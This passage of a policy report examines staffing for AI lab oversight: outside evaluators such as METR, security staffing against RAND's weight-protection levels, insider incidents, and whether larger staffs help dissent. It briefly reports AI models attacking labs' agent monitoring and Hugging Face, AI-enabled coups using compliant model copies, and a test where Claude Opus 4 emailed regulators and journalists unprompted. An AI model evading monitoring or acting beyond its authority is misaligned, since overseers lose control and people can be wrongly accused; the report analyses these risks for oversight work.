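| Attack on Anthropic's agent monitoring | 1 | 3 weeks | Some of the internal monitoring and security systems |
| Attack on OpenAI's agent monitoring | 2, one from Redwood Research | 3 weeks | Internal monitoring system |
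| Mythos 5.1 before release | Not stated | 10 business days with the model | Test scores, questionnaire, interview, METR's tests |
| Acceleration at Anthropic | About 2.5 full-time | 11 weeks | Internal data, about 15 interviews |

Two and a half people working for 11 weeks put in about 850 hours, assuming each works 1,600 hours a year. Studying each of the invented lab's four risks at that scale would take about 3,400 hours, or just over two years of one person's work. Repeating all four studies for each of the six releases would take nearly 13 full-time people. Large outside assessments therefore make more sense once or twice a year, with shorter checks before each release.

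Reviews can also lag behind new models. METR officially began its review of the February section on 6 March and published the review on 8 May. Some of those nine weeks were spent exchanging drafts. By publication, Anthropic had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which the review did not cover.

Outside help also takes the lab's staff time. Anthropic's staff answered more than two dozen questions from METR for an earlier review, and for the November assessment they had to give interviews and explain internal data. A lab with very few evaluators may struggle to support an outside team, even one that works for free.

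Evaluators also have gaps in their expertise. METR lacked the relevant knowledge of biological and chemical weapons and of cybersecurity, so it did not closely investigate whether AI research is a good early sign for other sciences. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that the company was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face.

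In October, Anthropic announced that it was giving a six-person METR team access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the team had company equipment and workspace, and that Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, thought expertise and repeatable tests mattered alongside access. Anthropic had committed to the arrangement a month earlier, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier lab do the same.

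Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, replied that METR has too few staff, is not independent enough, and that Anthropic can take away any authority it has. Six people are few next to Anthropic's 5,300 employees, and they could not follow everything the company does. But two and a half people were enough to show that a threshold might have been crossed, so six could do useful work on a few well-chosen questions.

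Gyges's point about independence is harder to answer. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some lab staff. One member of the November team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict checked this person's work. METR took no payment for the assessment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it can afford to hire. But it recruits from the same small pool of experts as the labs it evaluates, so hiring more of them could add to these ties.

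### What outsiders may see and publish

"External review" covers very different arrangements. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) called their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* relatively lightweight because it relied solely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but it made no redactions and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Anthropic also could have vetoed METR's review of the February section but did not. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic could edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text.

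A lab's veto over a review can affect it even if the lab never uses the veto, because reviewers may soften a criticism to avoid a dispute, and outsiders can't tell whether they did. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered four labs, avoided this problem because the companies had no right to approve it. However, METR cautions that the pilot wasn't designed to provide robust accountability.

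In the November assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose that it had done so. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. That concern is reasonable if faster progress is itself part of the danger, but the redactions leave readers relying on METR's judgement for the main conclusion. METR published a list of the types of evidence it had seen but could not describe, and acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

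Evaluators' access is also limited. Before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety and making models more capable. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR also lacked unrestricted access to internal systems and unreleased models.

More people would help check the redacted evidence. If a lab can't publish its data, it can let a second outside group that hasn't seen the first group's results analyse the data under the same confidentiality terms. Two groups the size of METR's would need five full-time people for 11 weeks. Readers still couldn't see the data, but they would know whether the two groups had reached the same answer.

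### What rules ask of evaluation staff

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI covers evaluation staff in more detail than most rules do. Companies can sign it to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under the code, teams evaluating models that may pose systemic risks should combine technical skill with knowledge of the particular risk. Members can qualify with a doctorate or equivalent experience, a respected evaluation method they developed, or about three years of relevant work. The teams should also have enough time, computing power, engineering support and access to the model.

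The code sets no minimum number of evaluators. It calls for qualified, independent external evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company searches and can't find anyone suitable. Its qualification standards would exclude people who don't know the subject, but they don't require varied training, so ten virologists all trained in the same laboratory would easily meet them.

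California's act requires large developers to disclose how far outside evaluators took part in assessing catastrophic risk, but does not require them to use any. Anthropic has signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Amodei's proposal goes further and would embed evaluators in a lab to check whether it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products. He cites the supervisors whom bank regulators sometimes place inside banks, but those supervisors have legal powers, while Anthropic's evaluators are there by invitation.

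Some existing powers to demand a review have gone unused. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose Anthropic's directors, could have requested an external review of the August report but had not. In his November article, he also backed a suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A subpoena could obtain redacted material, but Congress would need people who could interpret what it received.

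A regulator who wants varied evaluations would probably achieve more by requiring two separate groups to evaluate the gravest risks than by requiring a certain number of evaluators. The regulator could check compliance by asking for each group's tests and warning thresholds, dated before either group saw the results.

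## Staffing security without giving too many people access

Red-teamers, evaluators, researchers and engineers need access to the models they test or build, and security staff have to protect whatever those people can reach. A lab can have too few security staff while too many people have access.

A model's weights are the most valuable thing security staff protect, because a thief who has them can run the model without the lab's safeguards or monitoring. Security staff also protect training systems, because tampering with them could change how a model behaves, and users' data, including what customers have typed or uploaded. Few people need to read the weights directly, but many researchers need to change training code, and people who check alerts have to read some users' conversations. A lab therefore can't restrict access to all three equally.

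### One post, day and night

Attacks can come at any time, so security needs cover day and night. Keeping one person on duty around the clock takes 8,736 hours over a 52-week year, or about five and a half people working 1,600 hours each. The invented lab's ten security staff can fill one such post and have 7,264 hours left, about four and a half people's time, for everything else, such as installing updates, checking suppliers and reviewing new systems. Keeping two people on duty at all times would take 17,472 hours, more than the 16,000 the whole team has.

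The post takes the same number of hours however small the lab is, so any cut in staff falls on the other work.

| Security staff | Hours a year | Hours left after one constant post |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 9,600 | 864 |
| 8 | 12,800 | 4,064 |
| 10 | 16,000 | 7,264 |
| 24 | 38,400 | 29,664 |

If the hypothetical lab lost two of its ten security staff, it would lose 20% of their total hours but 44% of the time they have for other work. Growing the team from ten to 24 would give it about four times as much time for that work. Each extra reviewer of the same code adds less than the one before, but the first few hires on a small security team increase the time for other work by a larger percentage than they increase total hours.

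A lab can cover nights more cheaply by having someone on call at home, though they will respond more slowly. It can also save money by hiring an outside firm that watches several customers at once, but this gives another organisation access to the lab's systems.

### RAND's security levels

The best-known guide to protecting weights comes from RAND (2024), a US research organisation that consulted about 30 experts from labs, government and the security industry. The guide defines five security levels by the attackers each should stop, and each level includes the measures of those below it.

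| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Security team |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Possibly one person |
| 2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks | A qualified team, in-house or outside, on call at all hours |
| 3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | At least two dozen people or 5% of headcount, whichever is larger |
| 4 | Leading state-backed groups in their standard operations | About 100 people or more, at least ten with experience of such attackers |
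| 5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | No separate figure |

The invented lab has enough security staff for level 2 but not for level 3, however many other employees it has. Once a lab has more than 480 employees, the 5% rule sets the requirement. A company with Anthropic's 5,300 employees would need 265 security staff for either level 3 or level 4, well above the 100 otherwise required for level 4. A rule like this makes sense because every new employee, even a salesperson, adds another laptop and account to protect.

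These figures are expert judgements, and RAND offers the levels as guidance, not a standard. The experts largely agreed about levels 1 and 2 but disagreed more about the higher ones. RAND considered level 5 impossible to reach in 2024. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* stated in July 2025 that no company met even level 3, though that may have changed since.

### How risk grows with access

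The detection formula also gives the chance that at least one person in a group lets an attacker in. Here *p* is the chance that a given person with access does so during a year, because of a bribe, a threat, a grudge or a stolen password. The table assumes *p* is 0.1%. Nobody knows the true rate, but the pattern would be similar for other small values.

| People with access | Chance of at least one compromise | Chance of at least two |
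|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.0% | 0.02% |
| 50 | 4.9% | 0.12% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.46% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 26% |

The first three rows match limits that RAND sets at level 3. Only 20 people may copy the weights, 50 may work with them directly on an isolated network, and 100 may run their own code on them through an interface that restricts how much data comes out. Everyone else uses the model through tools that don't reveal the weights.

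The last column shows the effect of requiring two people to approve every sensitive action, so that one compromised person cannot act alone. With 100 people, this rule cuts the yearly risk from 9.5% to less than 0.5%. With 1,000 people, the risk is still 26%, so the rule works much better when few people have access.

Both measures probably help less than the table suggests. One attacker may compromise both colleagues, and a busy approver may not look closely. A determined state would also concentrate on whoever still had access, so cutting access from 1,000 people to 100 might not reduce its chances by as much. RAND's experts disagreed strongly about how far to cut access. Some thought weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to roughly the low tens, while others considered such a cut unnecessary, unfeasible or unjustified.

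Limits on access to weights need not make oversight much narrower. Red-teamers and most evaluators work by sending prompts, so a lab could double its red team without giving anyone else access to the weights. Interpretability work is harder to do under these limits because popular software for it gives full access to the weights. If all 20 of the invented lab's alignment researchers needed direct access, they would take 40% of the 50 places.

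Research know-how is harder to restrict than model weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can give some of it away. The paper recommends dividing the research into compartments and giving people access only to those they need. This limits what one person can leak, but a safety researcher who sees only one compartment can't spot a danger that comes from combining two, so the lab should give at least a few oversight staff access to several.

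People outside the company who have access to its models can also greatly outnumber its employees. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, roughly 50,000 people used Anthropic's models through its human feedback platforms during the 11-month gap in classifier coverage that ended in April 2026. That is more than nine times Anthropic's later headcount. Using a model is much less dangerous than holding its weights, but if 0.1% of those people were compromised each year, that would be about 50 people. With a group that large, a lab has to rely on limiting what each person can do.

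### What the controls cost in staff time

Suppose the invented lab makes 30 sensitive changes each working day, and a second person spends ten minutes checking each one. The checks would take 1,250 hours over 250 working days. Engineers can do most of this checking for one another, but RAND's level 3 also requires security staff to review sensitive actions. If their review took another ten minutes per change, it would use 17% of the hours the security team has left after filling its constant post. It would also help to postpone non-urgent changes until the morning, because otherwise the lab needs a second approver awake all night.

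Limiting access reduces risk and also saves staff time, because everyone with access has to be screened. Level 3 calls for extensive checks every six months on anyone who can reach the weights or other sensitive systems. At an assumed five hours per check, screening 100 people would take 1,000 hours a year. Screening 1,000 people would take 10,000 hours, more than the invented lab's security team has to spare.

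Recording who accessed what takes little effort, but someone has to read the records. At level 3, software looks for unusual activity and people check a sample. Logs can deter a compromise and help people notice one sooner, but they don't stop one. Colleagues can also spot warning signs. RAND cites a US Department of Defense report which found that in almost 40% of cases where employees were convicted of taking data, people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. Giving staff an easy way to report such behaviour is probably one of the least demanding measures available to a small team.

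The higher levels take more time. Level 4 adds a wait of at least 24 hours before changes to the code that handles the weights, so that several people can see the changes and block them. At level 5, nobody may work on the system alone, so each hour of work takes at least two hours of staff time.

### Insiders and intruders so far

On 9 October 2026, US authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer on suspicion of hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. According to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), the device was installed on about 28 September and OpenAI staff found it about two days later. The engineer had no authority to attend meetings in the room. Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Must Stay In Custody In Recording Case* describes him as a former member of a product team. If the allegation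 is true, he needed only ordinary access to the building, so restricting access to model weights to a few people would not have stopped him. Staff found the device faster than a lab relying only on monthly sweeps, the frequency RAND suggests for level 3, which would take about two weeks on average.

The same month, OpenAI alleged that a former employee had sent more than 100 files about an unreleased device to personal accounts (Stanciuc, *OpenAI says ex-employee took device files before returning to Apple*, 2026). Apple denies the claims and says its own review found no evidence for them (Tech Times UK, *OpenAI Claims Ex-Employee Sent 100+ Secret Device Files to Personal Accounts*, 2026).

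Honest employees can also let an attacker in. RAND describes a breach at the password manager company LastPass that the press reported in early 2023. It began with media software on an employee's personal computer, and a security fix for that software had existed for more than two years.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. RAND counts at least one leak of a leading model and arguably two, citing press reports about Meta in March 2023 and Mistral in January 2024. These statements can both be true if a leak by someone who was allowed to have the weights doesn't count as theft, but neither covers thefts that nobody has discovered.

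Fast hiring adds to the risk. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that states are trying to recruit insiders at US AI companies and to place their own people in remote jobs under stolen identities. Anthropic's workforce grew by more than 200 people a month between the end of 2024 and September 2026, and a company growing that fast needs enough staff to vet each new employee properly.

### What labs have promised

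Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) recommends that the whole industry adopt security roughly in line with RAND's level 4 once models can either replace the scarce experts needed to develop new biological weapons or automate the work of large research teams. In the second case, it also recommends controls that even a company's chief executive could not bypass. But Anthropic does not commit to meeting these recommendations if other developers do not, because it thinks a careful developer could fall behind and leave less careful ones in the lead.

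Anthropic's existing protections, known as ASL-3, have a narrower aim. Its plans, published in October 2024, included temporary access to weights, approval by more than one person and manual monitoring. In May 2025 it amended the ASL-3 security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders. Previously, the standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. It therefore doesn't cover some of the people that RAND's level 3 is meant to stop.

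Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, updated in October 2026, aims to complete a strong majority of a list of security improvements by July 2027. These are public goals rather than firm commitments, and the public version doesn't give the number of staff working on them. Anthropic's *Previous goals* suggests that capacity has been limited. In May 2026 the company moved the deadline for the first phase of a project on isolated systems from mid-May to the end of September, so that the "relevant resources" could go to more immediate improvements. Those resources may have included computing power as well as people. By October the company had built prototypes to measure how much isolation slows work, and it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon.

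The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that some developers have committed to protecting weights from crime syndicates and insiders, while others have made no public security commitments. An assessor would have to ask developers without public commitments how many people have each kind of access and during which hours someone qualified is on duty.

### AI tools for attackers and defenders

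Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) covers misuse of its models from December 2025 to August 2026. It concludes that AI lets attackers target more of a victim's systems, faster and with fewer resources. A small security team may therefore face more attacks and have less time to respond to each.

The evidence that AI helps defenders is thinner, and much of it consists of plans. By January 2027, Anthropic wants AI to investigate some suspected cyber attacks by users, with little or no human involvement, and to search central records of its development work for security threats and worrying behaviour by insiders. Anthropic already has one measured result, from an automated system that attacks its biological weapons classifiers. The system matched or beat the best human entry from Anthropic's bug bounties in all 24 comparisons, and took a day or two instead of weeks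 or months. But this tested safeguards against misuse, not defences against intruders.

Defenders also have to fix the weaknesses they find. If an AI tool found 40 real weaknesses a week at the hypothetical lab, and each took four hours to fix and check, the work would take 8,320 hours a year. That is more than the security team has left after staffing its round-the-clock post. Unless AI also does much of the fixing, a better search tool could leave a small team with a longer list of known but unfixed weaknesses.

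Automation could save the most time at night. If software monitored the systems well enough for the lab to staff its post for only 40 hours a week and keep someone on call the rest of the time, the post would take 2,080 hours a year instead of 8,736. Even with 100 call-outs of four hours each, the lab would save more than 6,200 hours, nearly four people's time. However, someone on call would take longer to start responding than someone already at a desk, and that delay matters more when attackers work faster.

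Software that reads all of a lab's internal records has wider access than almost any employee. Copies of the same model also have the same flaws, so an attacker who could manipulate one copy could probably manipulate them all. Security staff have to limit and log these tools' access, as they do for people, which will take up some of the time the tools save.

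## Whether a larger staff makes dissent more likely to be heard

Oversight staff who find a danger still have to persuade someone to act on it. If their managers disagree, they can object in a meeting, appeal to someone more senior, refuse to do the work, resign or warn the public. A larger staff could make any of these more likely, but could also make each person easier to ignore.

### The arguments about numbers

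Suppose the invented lab's 20 evaluators all know that its leaders plan to release a model with a serious fault, and each has a 5% chance of objecting, whatever the others do. By the detection formula, the chance that at least one objects is 64%, and the chance that at least two do is 26%. With ten evaluators, the figures are 40% and 9%. Halving the team therefore cuts the chance of any objection by more than a third and the chance of two or more objectors by about two-thirds.

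Leaders also need people to carry out their plans, so a project that needs many workers can fail if enough of them refuse. The effect depends on who refuses. A release stops if the engineers who deploy the model stop work, but if the evaluators walk out, the lab loses its tests and can still release the model unless its rules require their approval.

The main argument against relying on a larger staff is that each person may feel less responsible for objecting, since someone in a team of 20 can assume that one of the other 19 will speak up. If being in the larger team halved each evaluator's chance of objecting, from 5% to 2.5%, the chance that at least one would object would be about 40%, the same as with ten evaluators at 5%.

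Large organisations also split up information, so many people each know something slightly worrying but nobody knows enough to object. *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (Lu, Yuan and McLeod, 2012) combined 65 experiments on this problem. Groups whose members each held different pieces of the evidence were eight times less likely to find the right answer than groups whose members all had the full evidence, partly because people mostly discussed the information they already shared.

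Managers can replace an objector more easily in a large team. If one of 20 similar evaluators refuses a task, the other 19 can absorb the work by each doing about 5% more. A lab with only one virologist can't redistribute the work this way, so a lone specialist may have more bargaining power than any member of a big team.

### Experiments on conformity

The psychologist Solomon Asch ran the classic experiments on dissenting alone and summarised them in *Opinions and Social Pressure* (1955). Groups of seven to nine students said aloud which of three lines matched a fourth in length. All but one student in each group worked for Asch, and in 12 of the 18 rounds they gave the same wrong answer. The 123 real participants went along with them in about 37% of those rounds, although people judging the lines alone made almost no mistakes.

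Asch then varied the size of the majority. Participants gave the wrong answer 13.6% of the time against two opponents and 31.8% against three, but larger majorities had little further effect. But when one other person gave the right answer, participants made a quarter as many errors as against a unanimous group.

Asch also tested what happened when participants lost their ally halfway through. Errors rose sharply when the ally joined the majority, but much less when the ally left for an appointment. A colleague who resigns over a danger may therefore leave the remaining objectors in a better position than one who stays and gives in, though an experiment lasting under an hour is weak evidence about people who work together for years.

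The basic result has held up fairly well. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The Power of Social Influence*, repeated the experiment with 210 participants in Switzerland, each facing five actors, and found an error rate of 33%. Paying people for correct answers reduced it to 25%. When asked for political opinions instead of judgments about lines, participants conformed 38% of the time. Bond and Smith (1996) reviewed 133 studies and found that conformity in the United States had fallen since the 1950s.

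For a lab, these results support a larger staff only if the extra people say what they think. Nineteen colleagues who privately agree with an objector but stay silent look like 19 opponents. Asking everyone to spend a few minutes writing down a judgement before a meeting would help, even in a team of four, since participants in one of Asch's variations conformed about a third as often when they wrote their answers privately.

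### Experiments on bystanders and refusal

Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, put students in separate rooms to talk over an intercom. The other voices each student heard were recordings, and one of the speakers seemed to have a seizure. Of the students who thought nobody else could hear it, 85% went for help before the seizure ended. The share fell to 62% among those who thought one other person was listening, and to 31% among those who thought four others were.

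The person in need would not necessarily have been worse off with more listeners. If two real listeners had each acted independently 62% of the time, at least one would have gone for help in 86% of cases. With five listeners at 31% each, at least one would have done so in 84%. The extra listeners would have almost exactly offset one another's hesitation, without making help more likely.

People did worse when they could see each other. In another 1968 experiment by Latané and Darley, smoke drifted into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Three-quarters of the students who were alone reported it. If students in groups of three had each acted independently at that rate, 98% of the groups would have reported the smoke, but only three of the eight groups did. Each person apparently took the others' calm as a sign that nothing was wrong.

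Later work is more encouraging about obvious dangers. A meta-analysis by Fischer, Krueger and colleagues (2011), covering more than 7,700 participants, confirmed that people help less when others are present, but found that this effect is weaker in dangerous emergencies. Philpot, Liebst and colleagues (2020), in *Would I Be Helped?*, studied security camera footage of 219 street conflicts in three countries. At least one bystander intervened in 91% of them, and someone was more likely to intervene when more bystanders were present.

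Problems at a lab are often ambiguous rather than obviously dangerous. People can easily explain away an unclear score or a slightly odd log, particularly if nobody else in the meeting seems concerned. A larger staff probably helps most once the danger is obvious, which may be late.

Stanley Milgram's experiments in the 1960s more closely resemble refusing an order at work. An experimenter told participants to give another person what they believed were increasingly strong electric shocks, and 26 of 40 continued to the maximum. When two fellow participants, both actors, refused first, only four of 40 continued to the maximum. Dividing the work made refusal much rarer. When someone else pressed the switch and the participant only did a supporting task, 37 of 40 continued to the maximum.

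A partial replication casts some doubt on the effect of allies. In *Replicating Milgram* (2009), Jerry Burger stopped each session at 150 volts for ethical reasons. At that point, 70% of the 40 participants in the basic condition were ready to continue, compared with 63% of the 30 who had just watched someone else refuse. That difference could easily be chance. Burger's participants saw one person refuse, while Milgram's saw two, so one dissenting colleague may not be enough to lead others to refuse.

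### The dismissals at OpenAI

In the week of 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate its models' attack on Hugging Face. Balesni had also worked on that investigation, and Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases.

OpenAI told Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, that it had found a pattern of misconduct by all three that clearly broke its rules on handling information, but it gave no specifics. Its public statement, quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), called the matter a "breach of trust" and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

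The three researchers' accounts differ, and only Korbak's is directly about METR. He reported that OpenAI told him orally that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, which he considered his job. Wang was told that she had accessed an executive's email. Korbak, Wang and Balesni explain in their joint letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that she had been given that access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it, but the department failed to do so. When she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she told the executive within minutes.

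Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable, meaning people can still spot bad behaviour by reading a model's written reasoning. According to the letter, he removed sensitive details before sharing documents, kept his managers informed and discussed the work with board members. All three deny leaking information to the press about the monitorability of OpenAI's Astra model.

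Both sides could be partly right. The letter concedes that OpenAI was writing its policies for the Hugging Face investigation as it went along, so Korbak may have followed the usual practice and still broken a rule. Without the investigation's findings, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI punished carelessness or found a reason to remove people it considered inconvenient.

The dismissals could discourage dissent either way, because the remaining staff have to guess what is allowed. If a similar episode made each of the hypothetical lab's 20 evaluators half as likely to object, the chance of any objection would fall from 64% to 40%, the same as if the lab had dismissed ten of them. A headcount would not show this loss. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations, which would be an easy way to limit the damage.

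They also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a reason to end its work with METR, but that has not happened. In November, OpenAI named METR as one of four organisations for its embedded assessments, which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised before the dismissals.

### David Robinson's resignation

On 3 October, David Robinson announced in The Atlantic that he had resigned from OpenAI after three and a half years. He says he led the writing of the safety reports for 12 of its launches. He argued that AI companies are not being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI moves too quickly from one launch to the next to take enough care (The News International, *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, 2026). He wants frontier labs to work more like nuclear power plants and busy airports, where redundant systems keep one person's mistake from becoming a disaster.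 He told NPR that OpenAI's "culture is broken" (Simon, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, 2026).

Redundancy requires more staff because two people do work that one could do. But Robinson's complaint is mainly about pace and habits, and he doubts that new rules alone would fix them. A lab that doubled its oversight staff but kept the same launch schedule would address only part of his complaint.

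OpenAI answers that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. It had also recently cancelled a model because of problems found in testing, halted the training of its most advanced models and warned more than 100 institutions about rogue agents. Those steps are good evidence that bad news can reach OpenAI's leaders and change their decisions, but weaker evidence against Robinson, who could reply that a more careful company would have had less to halt.

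### Protests and open letters elsewhere

One of the most effective staff protests at an AI lab came in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless he returned. He was back within five days. The staff won because the company could hardly have continued without them. However, the board they overruled was meant to oversee Altman, so staff power can also weaken a check on a leader.

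Google's employees have had less success. In 2018 about 4,000 signed a petition against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse US military drone footage. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to develop AI for weapons, then dropped the promise in 2025. In April 2024 employees held sit-ins over Project Nimbus, a cloud computing contract with the Israeli government. Google dismissed about 50 people and kept the contract. Both groups were a small part of a workforce of well over 80,000, and Google could replace anyone who left.

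| Action | People | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Google, Project Maven petition, 2018 | About 4,000 | Contract lapsed; weapons pledge lasted until 2025 |
| OpenAI, threat to leave, 2023 | Over 700 of about 770 | Board reinstated Altman |
| Google, Project Nimbus sit-ins, 2024 | About 50 dismissed | Contract continued |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, 2026 | 1,171 from several labs | OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it |
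| Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, 2026 | 1 | Senators united behind a bill; city council hearing |

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. The signatories, 394 of whom worked at OpenAI, included Anthropic's chief executive and several of its co-founders. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the letter from their official accounts, while Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, opposed its approach, according to Huxiu's *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026). The letter made a slowdown easier to discuss in public. But because Anthropic's chief executive signed it, it hardly shows whether staff can disagree with their boss. It also asked the government to act, so no lab had to change anything.

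Coxon's resignation letter had much more effect than one signature usually does. He left Anthropic in September after three years in pre-training research there and at OpenAI, warning that labs were gambling with people's lives. *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (The News International, 2026) reported that the letter had more than 100 million views within days and brought three senators with very different views on AI behind the same bill. New York's city council then invited him to testify while it considered its own AI bills. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). It is to Anthropic's credit that a senior employee could write this.

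Most resignations achieve less. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, he wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (Fortune, 2024). Altman and OpenAI president Greg Brockman answered that it was fine if reaching their safety bar delayed releases (Axios, *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit*, 2024), but OpenAI disbanded the team Leike had led. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of about 14 people who had left OpenAI's work on artificial general intelligence safety by that August, told Fortune that there was no coordination and that people were "individually giving up". Because they left separately, OpenAI had time to adjust to each departure, and it might have found a joint demand from all of them on the same day harder to absorb.

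### What protects an objector

A reporting channel helps if it reaches someone other than the manager whose decision is being questioned. Anonymous channels work better with more staff. If the invented lab has 20 evaluators, a complaint about the evaluations could come from any of them, but a complaint that only a virologist could make identifies the lab's one virologist. Small teams therefore need protection against retaliation more than they need anonymity.

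Handling reports properly also takes time. If the lab received 12 a year and spent 40 hours investigating each, it would have 480 fewer hours for other oversight work, or nearly a third of one person's year.

The power to delay a release matters more than either, because it lets an objection take effect without first persuading anyone. Suppose any of the 20 evaluators could postpone a release by three working days, and each did so needlessly once in 50 releases. With six releases a year, the lab would face a needless delay in about a third of them, or roughly two a year, and would lose about six working days. That seems a modest loss, though competitors' launches could make it feel larger.

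Contracts can stop employees from voicing dissent, whatever the size of the staff. In May 2024 Vox reported that departing OpenAI employees risked losing shares they had already earned unless they promised never to criticise the company. OpenAI then dropped the terms and released most former employees from them. In June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which called on labs to give up such agreements, let staff raise concerns anonymously with boards and regulators, and not retaliate against people who go public when other channels fail.

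California's SB 53 turned part of this into law, and its protections have been in force since 1 January 2026. Frontier developers may not punish a covered employee for reporting a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or use contracts to prevent such reports. Large developers must offer an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and brief officers and directors every quarter. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it had legitimate, independent reasons.

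The act has two gaps relevant to the events of 2026. It covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Coxon, as a pre-training researcher, would probably not have qualified, although other California law protects any employee who reports a suspected crime or breach of regulations to the authorities. The act also protects only reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with authority to investigate or fix the problem, which excludes reports to METR or a newspaper. An employee who shares a concern with an outside evaluator therefore depends mostly on the lab's own rules, which makes OpenAI's lack of clear rules a bigger problem.

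### Replacing people who could refuse

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that automation could remove a check on leaders' power. Even a dictator needs the cooperation of soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom may refuse. A leader would no longer need them if AI systems loyal to that leader could do their jobs. The same could happen on a smaller scale at a lab whose head used AI systems to train, test and deploy models with only a handful of trusted staff.

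One reply is that developers could train AI systems to refuse. Davidson and his co-authors themselves recommend rules against models helping with coups, along with audits for hidden loyalties. Anthropic adopted a similar idea in its January 2026 constitution for Claude, which sets out how the company wants its model to behave. In it, Anthropic asks Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that illegitimate seizures of power have traditionally required, and to refuse to take part even if the request comes from Anthropic.

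An AI system has no career or shares to lose, so a well-trained one might refuse more reliably than a person. But its copies don't refuse independently. If carrying out an improper order takes 40 people, and each independently has a 5% chance of refusing, there is an 87% chance that at least one refuses. If 40 copies of a model with the same 5% chance replace them and all respond alike, the chance is only 5%. A leader can also reword a request and try again after a copy refuses, whereas a person who has refused remembers the request and may tell someone.

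Whoever controls training controls what the model refuses. Labs already make versions without safeguards to use in testing, and a leader with access to one would have a workforce that hardly ever objects. Trained refusal therefore works as a check on leaders only if several people have to approve changes to the model and outsiders can verify which version is doing the work.

Training models to report wrongdoing is harder still. In tests that Anthropic published in 2025, Claude Opus 4 sometimes emailed regulators and journalists about apparent fraud when it had the tools to do so and was told to act boldly. A model sees only part of the situation and can easily be mistaken or fooled by planted evidence. If it had a million conversations a day and wrongly reported one in 10,000, it would accuse 100 people a day. In its constitution, Anthropic tells Claude to more or less rule out unauthorised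 whistleblowing for now, which seems sensible. Claude can still refuse and raise concerns with the people it works for, but reports to outsiders depend on employees who know enough about the work to recognise a problem.

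## What AI systems can already do in place of oversight staff

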